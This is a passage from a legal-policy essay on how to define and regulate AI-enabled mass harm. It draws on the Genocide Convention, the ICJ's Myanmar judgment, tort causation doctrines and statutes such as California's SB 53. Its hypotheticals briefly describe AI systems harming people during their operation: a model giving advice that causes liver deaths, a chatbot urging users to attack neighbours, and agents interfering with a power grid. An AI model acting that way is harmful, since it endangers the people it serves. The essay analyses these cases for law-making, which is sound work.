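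An early draft of the Convention gave lack of proper food, hygiene and medical care as examples of destructive conditions of life. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Rohingya Hunger as State Policy*, the drafters removed the examples to avoid accidentally excluding any method. The Convention's closed list of acts therefore includes one, inflicting such conditions, that leaves the method open.

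In *Akayesu*, the Rwanda tribunal said the Genocide Convention's clause on destructive conditions of life covers methods such as a subsistence diet, systematic expulsion from homes, and cutting essential medical services below the minimum. Proving their use has been harder. In 1994 thousands of Tutsi took refuge in churches and a stadium in the Kibuye region without enough food, water or medical care. In 1999 the tribunal convicted the region's prefect, Clément Kayishema, of genocide for the massacres that followed, but not under this clause. The killers meant to murder these people quickly, not through hunger, and the judges thought the deprivation too brief to destroy the group.

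Expulsion can break up a group without killing its members. The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held in *Stakić* (2003) that expelling a group is not genocide by itself. Without direct evidence of a plan to destroy the group, the tribunal looks at how likely the conditions were to kill. It considers what the conditions were, how long they lasted and how vulnerable the people were, since a month on half rations is more likely to kill infants than soldiers.

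The International Criminal Court included the clause in its second arrest warrant for Omar Al Bashir in 2010. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Sudanese forces had contaminated wells and water pumps in Darfur and had driven people from their land. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a low standard of proof, and no trial has tested the allegation.

The International Court of Justice found no genocide under Article II(c) in either of its Balkan cases. The Lowy Institute's *Starvation as a weapon*, written before the Myanmar judgment, called Article II(c) one of the Convention's least examined provisions and suggested that the Myanmar case could change that. In that case, The Gambia accused Myanmar of a "policy of forced starvation", which included taking the farmland where the Rohingya grew their food.

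The claim failed. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026), the judges accepted that systematic expulsion can fall under the clause, but The Gambia had not shown that the conditions were objectively capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the Rohingya. The judges recalled reaching a similar conclusion in Croatia's case. deHahn describes the same gap in the evidence on Myanmar's restrictions on basic goods and services. Myanmar still lost the case because of the other three kinds of act.

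The judges did consider some lasting harm, under the clause on serious bodily or mental harm. As EJIL: Talk! reports, they held that displacement can cause grave and lasting psychological injury when it separates families, destroys homes and keeps people from returning for years. The six dissenters doubted that the evidence showed severe enough harm, and warned against confusing displaced people's suffering with the elements of genocide.

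### What "calculated" leaves out

The wording of Article II(c) became stricter during drafting. The 1947 draft covered conditions *likely* to kill, while the spring 1948 draft covered conditions *aimed* at causing death. Under the final text, the perpetrator must "deliberately" inflict conditions "calculated" to destroy the group.

In English legal usage, "calculated" sometimes means "likely". A 1952 English statute, for example, allows certain claims over false statements "calculated to cause pecuniary damage", and courts ask whether the statement was likely to cause it. The Convention's French text, which is equally authoritative, refers to conditions *devant entraîner* the group's destruction, roughly "that are bound to lead to" it. The ICJ's test of objective capability fits this reading quite well. But this reading still requires a plan, because the perpetrator must inflict the conditions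 deliberately and, under the opening words of Article II, intend to destroy the group.

Two invented food programmes show the effect. In the first, the army from Case D uses its AI system to ration food and sets the rations in one ethnic group's district too low to live on. In the second, a ministry's AI system for detecting food aid fraud wrongly flags the district's shared surnames as duplicate claims and cuts off the same number of people. Both programmes cause the same hunger, but only the first falls under Article II(c).

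Suppose the ministry's officials learn of the error after three months and leave the system running to save money. They are now inflicting the conditions knowingly, and perhaps deliberately. They still do not intend to destroy the group, so a prosecutor would have to charge them with a crime other than genocide.

A definition of AI-enabled mass harm could adapt part of the Genocide Convention's clause on "conditions of life". It could cover conditions that deprive people of food, water, power or medical care and are objectively capable of causing mass death, whether or not anyone has died yet. The drafter should then replace "calculated" with "likely" and address state of mind only in the definition's mental element.

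### Case C in numbers

Even that wording would not settle Case C, where it is hard to show that any harm happened. Suppose the model's 200 extra deaths a year are all from liver failure, which normally kills 1 in 10,000 people a year. About 20,000 of the 200 million users would die of it each year even without the model.

That number varies from year to year by chance. For rare and independent events, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is about the square root of the expected number, and the square root of 20,000 is about 141. An excess of 200 deaths is 1.4 times the typical variation, so a total at least that high would occur in about one year out of 13 even if the model were harmless.

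The excess becomes clearer over time because it grows in proportion to the number of years, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

| Years of data | Deaths expected without the model | Typical random variation | Extra deaths | Extra deaths ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 141 | 200 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
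| 10 | 200,000 | 447 | 2,000 | 4.5 |

Researchers often treat a ratio of about two as the minimum for taking a result seriously. After ten years, when 2,000 people have died, the ratio is 4.5, and chance would produce such an excess only about once in 250,000 tries.

These figures hold only if the normal death rate is known exactly, which it never is. If the real rate among users were 1 per cent higher than the official estimate, that error alone would account for 200 deaths a year, the entire apparent excess. More years of data would not help, because the error would grow as fast as the excess. A 1 per cent difference could easily arise if the model's users were slightly older than other people or drank slightly more.

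The developer could avoid this problem by giving a corrected version of the model to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. The uncorrected half would have about 100 more deaths a year, but the difference between the halves typically varies by about 142. The ratio of excess deaths to typical variation would be only 0.7 after one year and 2.2 after ten. A developer that suspected its model's advice was killing people could also hardly justify leaving 100 million users without the correction for ten years.

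Death statistics also show only a model's net effect. If a model caused 200 deaths from liver failure a year and its good advice prevented 300, the total would fall by 100, and the statistics would not show the 200 deaths it caused. A statute that counts deaths from population data should specify whether it means deaths caused or the net change in deaths.

An individual family would have a weaker statistical case. Of the 20,200 users who die of liver failure in a year, the model accounts for 200, or about 1 per cent. A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss. Where the only evidence is statistical, some American courts ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk, as a federal appeals court did in 1995 in *Daubert*, a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The model in Case C raises the risk by 1 per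 cent, so no family could meet this test, however many years of data it had.

Better records could change the result. Suppose the developer's logs show that the model recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller to only 200,000 of its users, and that all 200 extra deaths occurred among them. About 20 people in a group that size would normally die of liver failure in a year, but 220 did. The model would account for 91 per cent of those deaths, and each of the 220 families could probably prove its case.

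A legislature could help victims a great deal by requiring developers to keep records of medical and safety advice, and by letting independent researchers match those records with death certificates. This would be a real intrusion on privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. To limit this, the researchers could work with coded identities and contact a family only if they found a strong link between the advice and the death.

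### One incident or twelve months

California's SB 53 counts only deaths and injuries "arising from a single incident", so it would not cover Case C even if the harm continued for a century and killed 20,000 people. The same rule would exclude deaths from asbestos, which the World Health Organization estimates at more than 200,000 a year.

Requiring a single event prevents a law from adding up deaths over an unlimited period, which would eventually put nearly every widely used product over the threshold. But a legislature can prevent that with a fixed counting period instead. The ecocide panel took a different approach, accepting "long-term" damage as an alternative to widespread damage.

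The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, sets a threshold of 100 deaths, either from one event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve months. Case C meets it with 200 deaths, provided the claimant can prove that the model caused them. Because the bill counts deaths from all of a developer's models together, a company could not stay below the threshold by replacing its model every few months.

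The wording also appears to cover delayed harm. On a natural reading, the twelve months limit the period in which the models operated, and the deaths can come later. If a model gave dangerous advice throughout 2027 and 100 users died of it between 2028 and 2035, those deaths would count together. The institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is less clear, because it describes the harm as "measured per event or over any 12-month period". A court could take that to mean the deaths must fall within a year. The bill should specify whether the twelve-month limit applies to the models' operation or to the deaths.

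A threshold based on the number of deaths favours developers with few users, even if their models are more dangerous. A model that kills one in a million users each year reaches the threshold if it has 100 million users, because it causes 100 deaths. A model that is ten times as dangerous to each user does not reach it with five million users, because it causes only 50. A drafter could add a second test based on the death rate, with a minimum number of deaths to exclude products with a handful of users.

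The institute's summary argues that victims face an "impossible burden" when they have to prove negligence or a defect, because the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Strict liability removes that burden, but the bill still requires harm "caused by" the model, and causation is the family's problem in Case C. A state attorney general, who can also sue under the bill, is in a better position because showing that the deaths passed the threshold would require proving their number but might not require naming the victims.

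A civil court might also accept less evidence than a scientist would. Suppose there were 200 more deaths than expected in the first year. If the judge had no prior reason to think any size of effect more likely than another, there would be about a 76 per cent chance that the model had caused at least 100 of them. That meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", even though medical researchers would probably consider the result inconclusive. But the judge should be more sceptical if nobody can explain how the advice damages the liver, or if the claimant searched through fifty causes of death before finding one with an excess.

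### Proof of causation in toxic-harm cases

Courts have faced similar gaps in proof with dust, asbestos and medicines, and have sometimes relaxed the ordinary rule on causation.

**Material contribution** began with the British case of *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker had developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from a hammer, and his employer was not at fault for that. The rest came from grinding machines, and the employer had failed to maintain their dust-extraction system. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because dust from the grinding machines had contributed materially to the disease. The worker did not have to show that he would have stayed healthy without that dust.

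SB 53 uses similar words in its test of whether a developer's work will "materially contribute" to deaths. The doctrine would help the family of a man whose liver failed partly because he drank and partly because he took the dose a model recommended, but not a family that can't show the advice played any part in the illness. If the advice slightly worsened every user's liver disease, all 20,200 families might claim full compensation even though there were only 200 excess deaths.

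A court can base liability on **increased risk** when no one can prove which defendant caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Medical science could not identify which exposure had started the cancer, so each employer could deny responsibility. The House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages from any employer that had materially increased their risk.

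Britain's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) to a woman who had worked in a steel drum factory. Asbestos there had raised her risk by only 18 per cent over the risk from the general environment, far short of doubling it, but her family still won. Case C's 1 per cent is much smaller, and a judge might consider it too trivial to count. *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) also limits the rule. Doctors had given a premature baby too much oxygen, and he went blind. The House of Lords refused to accept an increased risk in place of proof of causation, because four or five other conditions common in premature babies could have caused the blindness. Liver failure has many causes too, so the families in Case C would face the same objection.

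**Market share** liability deals with uncertainty about which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff attributed her tumour to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

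Market-share liability would help a family that knew its relative had followed a chatbot's advice but not which company's chatbot it was, though it would not help the family prove that a chatbot was responsible. It works best when the products are identical, as the DES pills essentially were. If one model gives dangerous advice ten times as often as another, dividing the damages by number of users would make the safer company pay for some of the deaths the other caused. The court should instead divide them by each company's share of the dangerous advice.

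**Proportional liability**, which the American legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed for mass exposure in 1984, fits Case C more closely than any of these doctrines. Every affected family would receive compensation in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the death. If a court valued a life at $1 million, each of the 20,200 families would receive about $9,900, and the developer would pay $200 million, the full value of the 200 lives lost. The total would be right, but families who lost nothing because of the model would receive a small windfall, and the 200 who lost a relative because of it would get 1 per cent of what the law would otherwise give them.

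Administrative costs could use up much of a $9,900 payment, particularly if each family needed a lawyer. The British nuclear industry's voluntary scheme pays workers with cancer part of the usual compensation when the chance that radiation caused the disease is at least 20 per cent, and the full amount at 50 per cent. A minimum like that makes a scheme manageable, but it would exclude every family in Case C. When a risk is spread this thinly, it probably makes more sense to charge the developer for the total harm and spend the money on something that benefits users generally, such as treatment or research.

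In criminal law, the prosecutor normally has to prove the cause of each death beyond reasonable doubt. Courts have occasionally accepted population data as the main evidence. In 1981 a new illness in Spain killed more than 300 people, and investigators traced it to industrial rapeseed oil that traders had sold for cooking. Scientists never conclusively identified the poison, but in 1992 Spain's Supreme Court accepted the statistical link between the oil and the disease as proof of causation. The disease had not existed before, so there were no ordinary cases to confuse with those caused by the oil, whereas Case C has 20,000 ordinary cases. A prosecutor could still charge the developer with an endangerment offence without having to identify a victim.

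### Time limits and conduct before the law existed

Slow harm also takes time to discover, and most legal claims expire, though genocide charges do not. The Convention has no provision on limitation periods, but Article 29 of the Rome Statute rules them out for all crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction, including genocide, and US federal law does the same for genocide. The Cambodian tribunal convicted Nuon Chea in 2018 for crimes that had ended almost forty years earlier.

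The case for following this rule is strong for people who intended mass deaths, since they may have hidden the evidence. It is weaker for reckless conduct, because an engineer accused thirty years after ignoring a warning might no longer be able to find the colleagues and test results that explained her decision. A long but fixed period, perhaps twenty years, would be a reasonable compromise for the lesser offence.

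Under the principle of legality, a new offence can cover only conduct that occurs after it takes effect, however long the limitation period and even if the death comes later. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, a new offence takes effect in July and a user dies in September. The developer cannot be guilty of that offence for the March release. If it runs the model on its own computers, however, it can stop offering it at any time, so continuing to offer it after July could be an offence. A developer that published the model's weights in March cannot withdraw them, because other people already have copies. The legislature could only impose new duties on that developer, such as warning users of a danger it later discovers.

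Legislatures also have less freedom to reopen old criminal cases than old civil ones. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot revive a prosecution after the time limit has expired, although a legislature can generally extend a time limit that is still running. For civil claims, New York passed a law in 1986 giving people injured by DES, asbestos and three other substances one year to bring claims that had already expired, and the state's highest court upheld the law in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989).

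New York had to reopen those claims because its limitation period had started at exposure, often decades before anyone fell ill. In *Cartledge v E. Jopling & Sons* (1963), British steelworkers with lung disease similarly lost their claims because time had started to run when the dust damaged their lungs, before they could have known about it. Parliament changed the rule the same year. In England, the usual three years for a personal injury claim now run from the injury or, if later, from the date when the claimant knew or should have known certain facts, including that the injury was attributable to the conduct in question.

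The ARCH Act gives claimants six years from when they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, "the injury". A family knows about a death immediately but may not know for years that an AI model contributed to it. On a literal reading, the families of people who died in the first year of Case C would lose their claims by the seventh year, just as the statistics were becoming persuasive. Some courts would interpret "injury" to include its cause, but others might not, so the English wording is safer for a drafter to use.

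Some laws add a final deadline that applies whatever the claimant knew. The European Union's new directive on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, sets it at ten years, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear. The ARCH Act has such a cut-off only for published weights, covering harm that occurs within five years of release. Suppose a model with published weights tells users that the old insulation boards in their homes are safe to saw, and the boards contain asbestos. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so the five years would end before almost anyone fell ill, and even the European Union's 25-year deadline would exclude many of those who did.

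Developers should have to keep relevant evidence for at least as long as the legislature allows victims to sue. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. If a harm took decades to appear, as mesothelioma does after asbestos exposure, then by the time victims could sue, the developer might lawfully have deleted the test results that showed what it knew.

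## Deciding what the definition triggers and where to enact it

Time limits and record-keeping matter only if a definition has legal consequences. A definition of AI-enabled mass harm can serve four purposes: punishing individuals, holding states responsible, imposing duties on companies, and compensating victims. Wording that is precise enough for one of these purposes may be far too vague for another.

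An example is "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", which the ARCH Act, the model bill on strict liability, counts as catastrophic harm. The phrase is harmless in a reporting rule, because a company that isn't sure whether a two-hour power cut is "significant" can send a report anyway. In a compensation claim, a judge can settle doubtful cases, and the loser pays money. But an engineer who faced ten years in prison over the same power cut could fairly object that nobody had known what counted as "significant".

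| Job | How exact the wording must be | What the Genocide Convention provides |
|---|---|---|
| Punish individuals | Very exact, because courts construe crimes strictly | Articles III and IV |
| Hold states responsible | Broad standards are usable, such as "all means reasonably available" | Articles I and IX |
| Impose duties on companies | Broad terms are fair if a regulator explains them in advance | Nothing |
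| Compensate victims | The harm can be broad, but claimants must be able to prove their loss and its cause | No article of its own; courts apply the general law of state responsibility |

Each of these jobs has to be done separately. The Myanmar judgment concerns only the state, so the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, afterwards called for trials of the individuals responsible, as Velez (2026) reports in *Myanmar*. In November 2024, the ICC's prosecutor had requested a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, for crimes against humanity rather than genocide.

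A statute can define the harm once and then set separate conditions for each consequence. It should also state which consequences depend on the definition, since Illinois's SB 3444 and New York's early text use similar wording for opposite purposes.

### Punishing conduct before anyone is hurt

Article III of the Genocide Convention makes conspiracy, incitement and attempt punishable even if no one dies. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit genocide. The ICC's Rome Statute covers incitement and attempt but not conspiracy. It defines an attempt as requiring a "substantial step" towards the crime, and it exempts anyone who completely and voluntarily gives up the attempt.

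If the police in Case A arrest the man an hour before he releases the pathogen, he is guilty of attempted murder. If they arrest him a month earlier, when he has only asked the model for instructions, a court may well call this preparation, which usually does not count as an attempt. If he had planned the attack with a friend, prosecutors could charge both with conspiracy. But he used a model instead, and the law does not treat a model as a person who can agree to commit a crime. Someone who plans an attack with AI instead of human accomplices can therefore avoid a conspiracy charge.

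A preparation offence would close this gap. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for a terrorist act with the intention of carrying it out, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. An AI statute could also cover anyone who uses a model to prepare for a mass killing they intend to commit. The intent requirement would protect a vaccine researcher or novelist who asked the model the same questions.

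None of these offences covers the chief executive who ignored the tester's memo, because she did not intend any deaths. A legislature would need an endangerment offence like the one in the ecocide proposal to cover her.

### The duty to prevent

Article I also obliges states to prevent genocide. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached this duty at Srebrenica and had failed to cooperate fully with the Yugoslavia tribunal.

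Once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk of genocide, how much it must do depends on its influence over the people likely to commit it. The government in Belgrade had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons, so the judges expected more of it than they would of a distant government with no ties to the killers.

However, a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, so a government that ignored every warning has not breached it if none occurs. An AI law should not copy this condition. If the chief executive releases the model despite the memo and nobody misuses it, a regulator should still be able to act against the company.

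The judges in the Myanmar case found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide. According to Amos (2026), in *The Court Finally Said the Word*, they held that Myanmar knew or should have known of a serious risk and did nothing. The finding concerns Myanmar's failure to restrain civilians who joined the security forces in the attacks. The court did not need to ask whether Myanmar had prevented its own army's genocide, because it had reasoned in 2007 that a state cannot have prevented a genocide in which it took part.

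The court can also issue orders while a case is pending. The Gambia filed its claim on 11 November 2019, and on 23 January 2020 the judges ordered Myanmar to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts and to preserve evidence, as the IIMM recounts. The order took ten weeks, while the final judgment took seven years. But Myanmar burned the remains of at least five Rohingya villages in May 2020, and in 2026 the judges found that it had violated the order.

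An AI law needs a similar power, with a court nearby that can enforce it. If a company's agents started interfering with a power grid, the most useful remedy would be an order to switch them off that same day.

### Incitement and AI-generated speech

The offence of "direct and public incitement" is complete as soon as someone calls for genocide, whether or not anyone acts on it. *Of Code and Consequence* (Anand, 2024) notes that genocide is the only international crime for which public incitement is an offence in itself. The United States tried to remove incitement from the draft Convention in 1948 because it feared for press freedom, but it lost the vote.

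The Rwanda tribunal distinguished incitement from hate speech in a case about the radio station RTLM. In 2007 its appeal judges held that some broadcasts after the killings began in April 1994 were incitement, because they called for the extermination of the Tutsi. The judges did not find that earlier broadcasts were incitement, because these were hateful but did not clearly call for killing. They upheld the incitement conviction of Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the station's founders, because he had failed to stop the later broadcasts. He had once stepped in to halt the station's attacks on UN peacekeepers, which was part of the evidence that he could have stopped those broadcasts.

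The Gambia made a similar claim against Myanmar. *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Jessica Jones, a lawyer for The Gambia, pointed to an August 2017 Facebook video in which a soldier showed "clear encouragement of genocidal violence". The International Court of Justice rejected the claim by 14 votes to one, holding that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. But the court used hate speech as evidence of intent, so speech can help to prove genocide even where a claim of incitement fails.

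AI can contribute to incitement in several ways, and the law deals with some of them much better than others:

- **A person uses a model to write 10,000 posts that call for killing a minority.** The law treats him like a man with a printing press. He chose the message, and the software only made him faster.
- **A platform's algorithm promotes such posts because users react to them.** The people who wrote the posts may be guilty, but the engineers wanted clicks. A person who incites genocide must personally intend the group's destruction.
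- **A chatbot, with no instruction to do so, urges many of its users to attack their neighbours.** Nobody intended this, so nobody committed incitement. It may not even be "public". In 2010 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges overturned a senior official's incitement convictions because he had spoken only to people at roadblocks. A million private chats could reach more people than RTLM did without any of them being a public speech.

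Anand wants to hold the creators and operators of such AI systems liable by borrowing "piercing the corporate veil", a doctrine from company law that courts use to make owners answer for their company's debts. Creators and operators would be liable if they failed in their duty to program or monitor a system and it foreseeably broke international criminal law. This would be a reasonable basis for compensation, but for a charge of incitement to genocide it would replace specific intent with something close to negligence.

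Anand also reads the Yugoslavia tribunal's 1999 appeal judgment in *Tadić* as implying that a person is liable merely for installing or launching an AI device that commits genocide. But the passage he quotes is about when a state controls an armed group. Under his reading, a technician who installed the device without knowing its purpose would be liable.

It would be better to keep incitement for people who want the killing and to give platforms and developers separate duties. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), a campaign statement published the day before the ruling, blames digital platforms for failing to prevent organised hate. A duty to act can address that failure without proof that Facebook intended anyone to be killed. The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes such a duty. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks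 their services create, including those from the algorithms that choose what users see. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### What California and New York require of developers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act attach duties of this kind to their shared definition of "catastrophic risk". Both apply most of these duties to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeds $500 million.

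A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. But Gluck points out that neither law explicitly requires particular safety tests.

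The laws differ more on reporting and enforcement:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
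| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

New York's shorter deadline is better for incidents like Case B, because other companies' agents may still be connected to the same grid. It will also produce more mistaken reports, which is acceptable if regulators treat early reports as provisional.

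California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the framework has some legal force before anyone is hurt. Suppose the company in the memo example had promised to hold back any model that gave better help with a pathogen than a textbook. Releasing the model would break that promise, even if no epidemic followed. If the company had written only that it "carefully considers" such results, the state would have a much weaker case. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, which a legislature could counter with minimum commitments.

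A penalty of $1 million is also small, at 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large". A company might earn more than the penalty by releasing a model a day earlier. The risk of bad publicity or a later negligence suit may be a stronger deterrent.

New York's approach suits broad wording for two reasons. Its regulators can make rules that clarify an unclear term before a developer has to comply with it. Large developers must also register, disclose their owners and pay a share of the programme's costs, so the office should have money to do this. However, victims cannot sue under the RAISE Act. Like SB 53, it uses its definition to impose duties on companies and leaves compensation and punishment for deaths to other laws.

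### Does human rights law already require states to regulate AI?

States may already have a duty to legislate. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They also rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. They conclude that governments must regulate even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

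Good authority supports the first step. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that states must have rules for dangerous activities. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, goes further, taking the view that a state can violate the right to life by failing to address a foreseeable threat even if nobody dies. This duty is broader than the duty to prevent genocide, though the committee's general comments do not bind states.

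The second step is weaker. Turkey's officials had a report about a known gas at a known place, whereas Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on extinction by AI. They need the precautionary principle to make up for the missing evidence. The European court has cited that principle, as in a 2009 case about cyanide from a Romanian gold mine, but international courts have applied it mainly to the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal scope is still debated.

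Their argument is stronger for smaller disasters than for the one they chose. A government that has seen test results showing that a model helps people make pathogens is in a similar position to the officials in Istanbul, and the right to life may require it to act even without an argument from precaution.

Enforcement is a separate problem in the two countries with the most advanced AI developers. The United States has ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, but it declared that its courts cannot apply the treaty directly, and it does not accept individual complaints to the UN committee. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. Even a government that accepted the duty would still have to choose between licensing, reporting and strict liability. Human rights law therefore helps argue against inaction, but it doesn't supply a definition.

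### Amending the Rome Statute

The most prestigious place to enact a new international crime is the Rome Statute, which can be amended under Article 121. Any member state can propose an amendment. If the members cannot reach consensus, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, which is more than 80.

Even after adoption, an amendment to the list or definitions of crimes binds only the members that accept it, one year after each does so, under Article 121(5). The ICC may not try the new crime when it is committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. Read literally, this protects members that reject the amendment but not countries outside the court. An American engineer whose model killed people in a country that had accepted the amendment could therefore face charges in The Hague, while an engineer from a member that had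 rejected it could not. The United States, which imposed sanctions on ICC judges in 2025, would oppose this result.

Making companies liable would be harder still. Article 25 limits liability to "natural persons," and changing that would probably fall under the general rule in Article 121(4). Such a change takes effect only after seven-eighths of the members, about 110 countries, have ratified it.

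The crime of aggression shows how long the process can take. In 1998 the drafters listed aggression among the ICC's crimes but could not agree on a definition, so the court had no power to try anyone for it. Members adopted a definition in Kampala in 2010. They also required 30 ratifications and a further decision, which they took in December 2017. The court's jurisdiction over aggression began on 17 July 2018, twenty years after the Rome conference adopted the court's Statute.

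Unless the Security Council refers a case, the ICC cannot try nationals of non-member states for aggression, so it cannot try Russia's leaders for invading Ukraine. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a special tribunal instead. If ICC members copied the same exemption into an AI crime, it would protect nationals of the United States and China, since neither country has joined the court.

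Aggression also had legal precedents that AI-enabled mass harm lacks. The Nuremberg tribunal had convicted people of it, and the UN had defined it for other purposes in 1974. An AI amendment would probably take at least as long.

### Writing a new treaty

A separate treaty could include countries that refuse to join the ICC and cover companies from the start. The planned convention on crimes against humanity suggests how long such a treaty might take. The International Law Commission finished a draft in 2019, and governments then disagreed for five years in the General Assembly's legal committee about whether to negotiate. In December 2024 the Assembly decided to hold a treaty conference in two sessions, in 2028 and 2029. A preparatory committee met in New York in January 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027. If all goes to plan, governments will have a final text ten years after the Commission's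 draft and will still have to ratify it.

The 2019 draft contains two provisions worth borrowing. It would require states to establish criminal, civil or administrative liability for companies where their own law allows it. It would also let states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, although a state could opt out. But the treaty would do little about AI accidents, because a crime against humanity requires an attack on civilians. It would cover Case D but would not help the families in Case B.

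Countries can agree on a treaty specifically about AI faster if it requires less of them. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI and human rights in May 2024, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding international treaty on AI risks. Its drafters deliberately kept the principles general, so they can guide governments but could not support a criminal charge. The convention also does not address extinction.

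### National law and the Convention's record

The Genocide Convention was quick to write and very slow to produce results.

| Event | Date | Years after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The General Assembly adopts the Convention | December 1948 | 0 |
| The Convention comes into force | January 1951 | 2 |
| An international tribunal convicts someone of genocide for the first time (*Akayesu*) | September 1998 | 50 |
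| The ICJ finds for the first time that a state failed to prevent genocide (Serbia) | February 2007 | 58 |
| The ICJ finds for the first time that a state committed genocide (Myanmar) | November 2026 | 78 |

The Genocide Convention's definition led to no conviction by an international court for nearly fifty years, and its wording explains little of that delay. Article VI referred to an international criminal court, but nobody created one during the Cold War. The Rwanda tribunal reached the first such conviction, in *Akayesu*, less than four years after the Security Council set it up. For AI, the choice of who enforces a definition may therefore affect its results more than another year of work on the text.

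National courts could act sooner. In 1950 Israel adapted the Convention's definition into a law on crimes against the Jewish people, adding the destruction of religious and cultural property, which the Convention's drafters had left out. In December 1961, 37 years before *Akayesu*, an Israeli court used this law to convict Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. However, the law applied to crimes committed before it existed, which a new AI offence should not do.

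National law also suits AI because it can bind companies, create a regulator and be amended every year. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York then adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk, so developers have only one to learn. If other legislatures did the same, they could establish a common definition without a treaty, but they would also copy its gaps, such as the single-incident rule that excludes Case C.

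The main weakness of national law is that developers can move abroad and pathogens can spread across borders. If one country made developers strictly liable and its neighbour did not, some would train their models in the neighbouring country. The first country can reduce this problem by applying its law to any model offered to its residents, as the European Union does, but it cannot easily arrest an engineer abroad or inspect a foreign laboratory.

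A short treaty could deal with that part of the problem by requiring its members to enact a common definition, prosecute or extradite suspects, and share incident reports. Several treaties on hijacking and terrorism already work this way, without an international court to try the accused.

Such a treaty would also need a way to check that members had passed the laws. Article V of the Genocide Convention requires states to enact the legislation needed to give the Convention effect. Myanmar ratified it in 1956, and in 2026 the court found, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar still had not enacted that legislation. An AI treaty could set a two-year deadline and require a public list of the members that miss it.

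## Testing four draft definitions on four cases

A legal definition's wording determines which disasters it covers, whether it appears in a treaty or a national law. The four short definitions below are invented for illustration, and each follows a pattern already described. In all of them, "frontier model" means a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

- **The intent definition** follows the Genocide Convention. *A person is guilty of a crime who, with the help of an AI system, kills or seriously harms members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, or deprives them of what they need to live, intending to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such.*
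- **The risk definition** follows the 2021 ecocide proposal. *A person or company is guilty of a crime if they develop, release or use an AI system unlawfully or wantonly, knowing of a substantial likelihood that this will kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. "Wantonly" means with reckless disregard for harm that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected benefits.*
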